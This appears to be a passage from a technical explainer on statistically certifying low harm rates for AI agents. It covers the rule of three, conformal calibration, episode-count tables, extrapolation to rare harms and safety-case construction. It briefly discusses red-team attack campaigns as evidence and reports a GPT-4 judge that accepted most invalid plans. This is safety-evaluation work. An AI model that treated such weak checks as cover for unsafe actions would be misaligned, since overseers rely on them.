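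The 1/(n+1) floor applies to any method that lets the agent run after a harm-free calibration record, whatever formula it uses. Suppose exactly one of the n+1 exchangeable episodes is harmful. Each is equally likely to be the harmful one, so with probability 1/(n+1) it is the new episode. The calibration record then contains no harm, so the method lets the agent run and the harm occurs.

### What a clean record shows

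The 1/(n+1) bound is an average over calibration sets, including those that would have revealed the danger. A team with one clean record wants to know how high its own agent's harm rate could still be. If episodes are independent and each is harmful with probability p, then n episodes are all clean with probability (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n calibration episodes contain no harm, the team can rule out a harm rate above about 3/n with 95% confidence, because any higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. Statisticians call the 95% formula the rule of three, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests of language models. After 1,000 clean episodes, the average guarantee is 0.1%, the 95% bound is 0.3% and the 99% bound is 0.46%. These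 bounds also hold if the team chose its gate's threshold on the same episodes, provided a looser threshold never removes a harm.

The version of the guarantee that KnowNo uses has the same limit. With 400 episodes and 99% confidence, it can ensure at most 98.9% coverage, and only if the engineer sets the threshold at the highest of the 400 scores.

Even an agent that is safer than required often fails a test that allows no harmful episodes. Suppose a team wants to rule out a harm rate of 0.1% and the agent's true rate is half that. The agent has only a 22% chance of completing the required 2,995 episodes without harm. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system twice as reliable as required and plans the test to limit both the risk of passing a bad system and the risk of failing a good one. To give this agent about an 80% chance of passing, the team needs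 roughly 19,400 episodes, of which up to 12 may be harmful.

Test episodes are often not independent, because engineers write many of them from a few templates. If each template has m variants and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, n episodes carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m−1)ρ) independent ones. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 episodes count as about 526, and the 95% upper bound on the harm rate rises from 0.3% to roughly 0.6%. Kaur describes this correction as an approximation and recommends modeling the dependence statistically when it is large.

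### What rarer harms cost

Ren and colleagues labeled 400 multi-step episodes in about four hours, or 36 seconds each. The last column below uses that pace to estimate the labeling time needed for the average guarantee.

| Harm rate to certify | Clean episodes, average guarantee | Clean episodes, 95% confidence | Clean episodes, 99% confidence | Labeling time, average guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
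| 1 in 100 | 99 | 299 | 459 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 100 hours |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 10,000 hours |

Ten thousand hours is about five years of full-time work, and reaching 95% confidence would take about fifteen years. Those episodes were short because the robot only had to sort three toy food items. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes to check a 50-step agent run, checking a million runs would take about 167 years of full-time work.

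Modest claims take less labeling effort. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, a person marks only 50 to 100 of a system's answers as right or wrong, which takes seconds per answer. But a perfect record on 100 answers certifies a reliability of only 100/101, or 99.0%.

A program that fills in the harm ledger reduces the labeling work, but if it misses harms, the true rate can exceed the bound. The team can estimate how many harms the program misses by planting runs with known harms among the episodes.

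Aviation engineers met the same limit decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, it would take over a million years to see a single failure with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise argued that it is often impossible to demonstrate that a system meets the most critical requirements.

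Fixing errors and extrapolating the improvement didn't solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 errors to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Adding a second safeguard doesn't solve the problem either, because both may miss the same harms. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish that safeguards fail independently when failure rates are this low.

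Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. A system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need only 16 days of testing. This exception may not cover an agent that handles a few tasks a day. A team can run thousands of copies at once, but someone still has to judge each result, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than running the software.

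### From one episode to a whole deployment

At a harm rate of 0.1%, 10,000 episodes include ten harmful ones on average, and the chance of having none is about one in 22,000. If the team's evidence is 999 clean episodes, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is equivalent to about 30 harmful episodes in 10,000.

Certifying that a whole deployment will be free of harm takes more test episodes than the deployment contains. If exactly one of the n tested and N deployed episodes is harmful, and all are exchangeable, the harmful one falls in the deployment with probability N/(n+N). Keeping this probability at 5% requires 19 clean tests for every deployed episode, or 190,000 tests for a deployment of 10,000.

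A marginal guarantee also allows harm to be concentrated in a few kinds of task. If payments make up 1% of episodes and all the harm occurs there, an overall harm rate of 0.1% means that one payment task in ten causes harm. Calibration can easily miss this, because a set of 999 episodes contains only about ten payment tasks and has a 37% chance of including no harmful episodes.

To certify 0.1% for payments, the team needs 999 clean payment tasks. Collecting them from ordinary use would take about 100,000 episodes. The team could stage payment tasks instead, but it would then have to show that the staged tasks resemble real ones.

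With 20 kinds of task, the average guarantee at 0.1% for each takes about 20,000 episodes in total. For 95% confidence that all 20 limits hold at once, each needs 99.75% confidence, which raises the bound from 3/n to 6/n and the total to about 120,000 episodes. Setting higher limits for some tasks reduces the total. A 5% limit on unwanted chat messages takes only 19 clean episodes under the average guarantee, which leaves more episodes for payments.

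### Extrapolating to harms that testing has not shown

A team that can't collect enough episodes can try to extrapolate from fewer, but this requires extra assumptions. Extreme value theory models the upper tail of a distribution, and engineers use it to estimate floods larger than any on record. In *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) fit a standard tail curve to the highest calibration scores and use it to estimate a threshold above all of them. They then use the upper end of a confidence interval for the threshold to allow for estimation error. If the true threshold has error rate α₁ and the interval misses it with probability at most α₂, coverage is at least (1−α₁)(1−α₂).

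In the flood forecasts, ordinary conformal intervals were either infinite or covered too few cases, and the new method improved on both problems. But its interval is reliable only if the tail follows the assumed curve closely enough. The method also needs graded scores, and a record of 1,000 zeros has no tail to fit. A planner's rare, confident mistakes may also have a different cause from the hesitation that produces most high scores.

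Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get a graded score by estimating how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer. A query that the model refuses once may still produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. They take the ten highest probabilities in a small test set, transform them so that they lie roughly on a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend the line. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all the settings they tried for this kind of forecast, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. Because about a third of the forecasts were too low, they can't serve as the upper limit that a safety claim needs.

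*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers more often. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of an answer from the real one. This method can estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 with 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the real model would contain a harmful answer only 5% of the time. But each estimate applies to one query, so a team still needs to know which queries users will send.

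Deliberate attacks can also provide more evidence per test than ordinary episodes. In an example from Kaur, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, about 4,400 harmless answers would provide equally strong evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. To know the 90% figure, the team has to try the campaign on models it knows are unsafe. The campaign's result doesn't show how often harm will occur in ordinary use.

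None of these methods covers kinds of harm that nobody has thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses the betting idea behind E-valuator to bound the chance that the next run shows a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. For a suspected rate u, a gambler's money grows by up to a factor of 1+u after each run without a new kind of failure and shrinks after a run with one. Once the money reaches $20, the team can rule out u with 95% confidence. The bound remains valid even if the team checks it after every run and stops when it is low enough.

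At the highest stake, the money reaches $20 after about 3/u runs without a new failure, so this bound needs no fewer runs than the rule of three. The full method needs somewhat more data because nobody knows in advance when new failures will stop appearing or how much to bet. It can still help a team find gaps in its harm ledger, as long as reviewers recognize a new kind of failure when they see it.

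### A safety claim for one planner

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes confidence bounds on harm rates among the evidence that such an argument can use, and notes that they are sensitive to assumptions of independence and stable conditions. For the food-sorting version of KnowNo, the claim could read:

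> At least 75% of plans will be correct for three-item sorting tasks drawn from the same source as the 400 calibration tasks, with the same language model, prompt and robot. The calibration method meets this target for at least 99% of calibration sets.

Each assumption needs its own evidence:

| Assumption | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| New tasks come from the same source as the calibration tasks | A comparison of logged tasks with the calibration set, repeated during use |
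| The calibration tasks are independent | A record of how the team sampled them, including shared templates or users |
| The labels are right | A second person's labels for a random sample |
| The text given to the model describes every relevant object | The measured error rate of the robot's vision |
| The person picks the highest-ranked correct option | Test questions with known answers, at the expected workload |
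| The model, prompt and settings stay the same | Version records, and new calibration after any change |

The claim covers plans, not completed tasks or harm. To extend it to completed tasks, the team must add the risk that the arm fails to carry out a correct plan. The arm completed 37 of 38 correct plans, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 12% at 95% confidence. Even if the person always answers correctly, the team can claim only that the robot completes at least 63% of tasks, with 94% confidence that both bounds hold. The observed completion rate was 74%.

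A claim about harm needs separate data on harm. If supervisors had watched 400 independent runs with the finished system and seen no harm, the team could claim a harm rate below 0.75% with 95% confidence. That limit depends on the formula used. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certification method for regulators based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages that the paper acknowledges is very conservative. With 400 clean runs, that inequality gives a limit of about 6%. Certifying a rate of 0.1% would take about 1.5 million clean runs with Hoeffding's inequality, but 2,995 with the formula behind the 0.75% figure.

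The first assumption in the table is the hardest to support. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking test cases to real ones, a test that finds no harm puts no limit on harm in deployment, because the test might almost never include the harmful cases.

Doubt about the assumptions can add more to the overall risk than the certified rate does. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) argues that developers should express their degree of belief in a safety case's main claim as a probability. Suppose a team has certified a harm rate of 0.1% but sees a 5% chance that the deployed tasks differ from the calibration tasks, which could raise the rate to 2%. The overall risk is then about 0.2% (0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%), and about half of it comes from the possible mismatch. More calibration episodes from the old source wouldn't reduce that half. Such doubts are realistic.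 In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that analyses claiming accidents are as improbable as regulators require are often wrong, even when the analyses are intensive and expensive.

For harms too rare to certify by testing, a team needs a safeguard that works whatever the model's error rate. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) gives the example of a block-stacking task in which a validator approves a plan only if it follows the rules and reaches the goal. The robot then never carries out an invalid plan, however many the model proposes. A second language model is no substitute for the validator. When GPT-4 judged the plans instead, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones.
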